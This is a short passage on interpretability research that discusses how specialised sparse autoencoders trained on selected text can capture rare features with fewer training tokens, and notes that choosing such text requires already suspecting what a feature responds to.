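Researchers could look for such a mechanism in specially chosen text. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialised sparse autoencoders for rare concepts. If a selection of text makes a feature a thousand times more common, the dictionary needs a thousandth as many training tokens for the feature to occur τ times. But researchers can only choose such text if they already suspect what the feature responds to.
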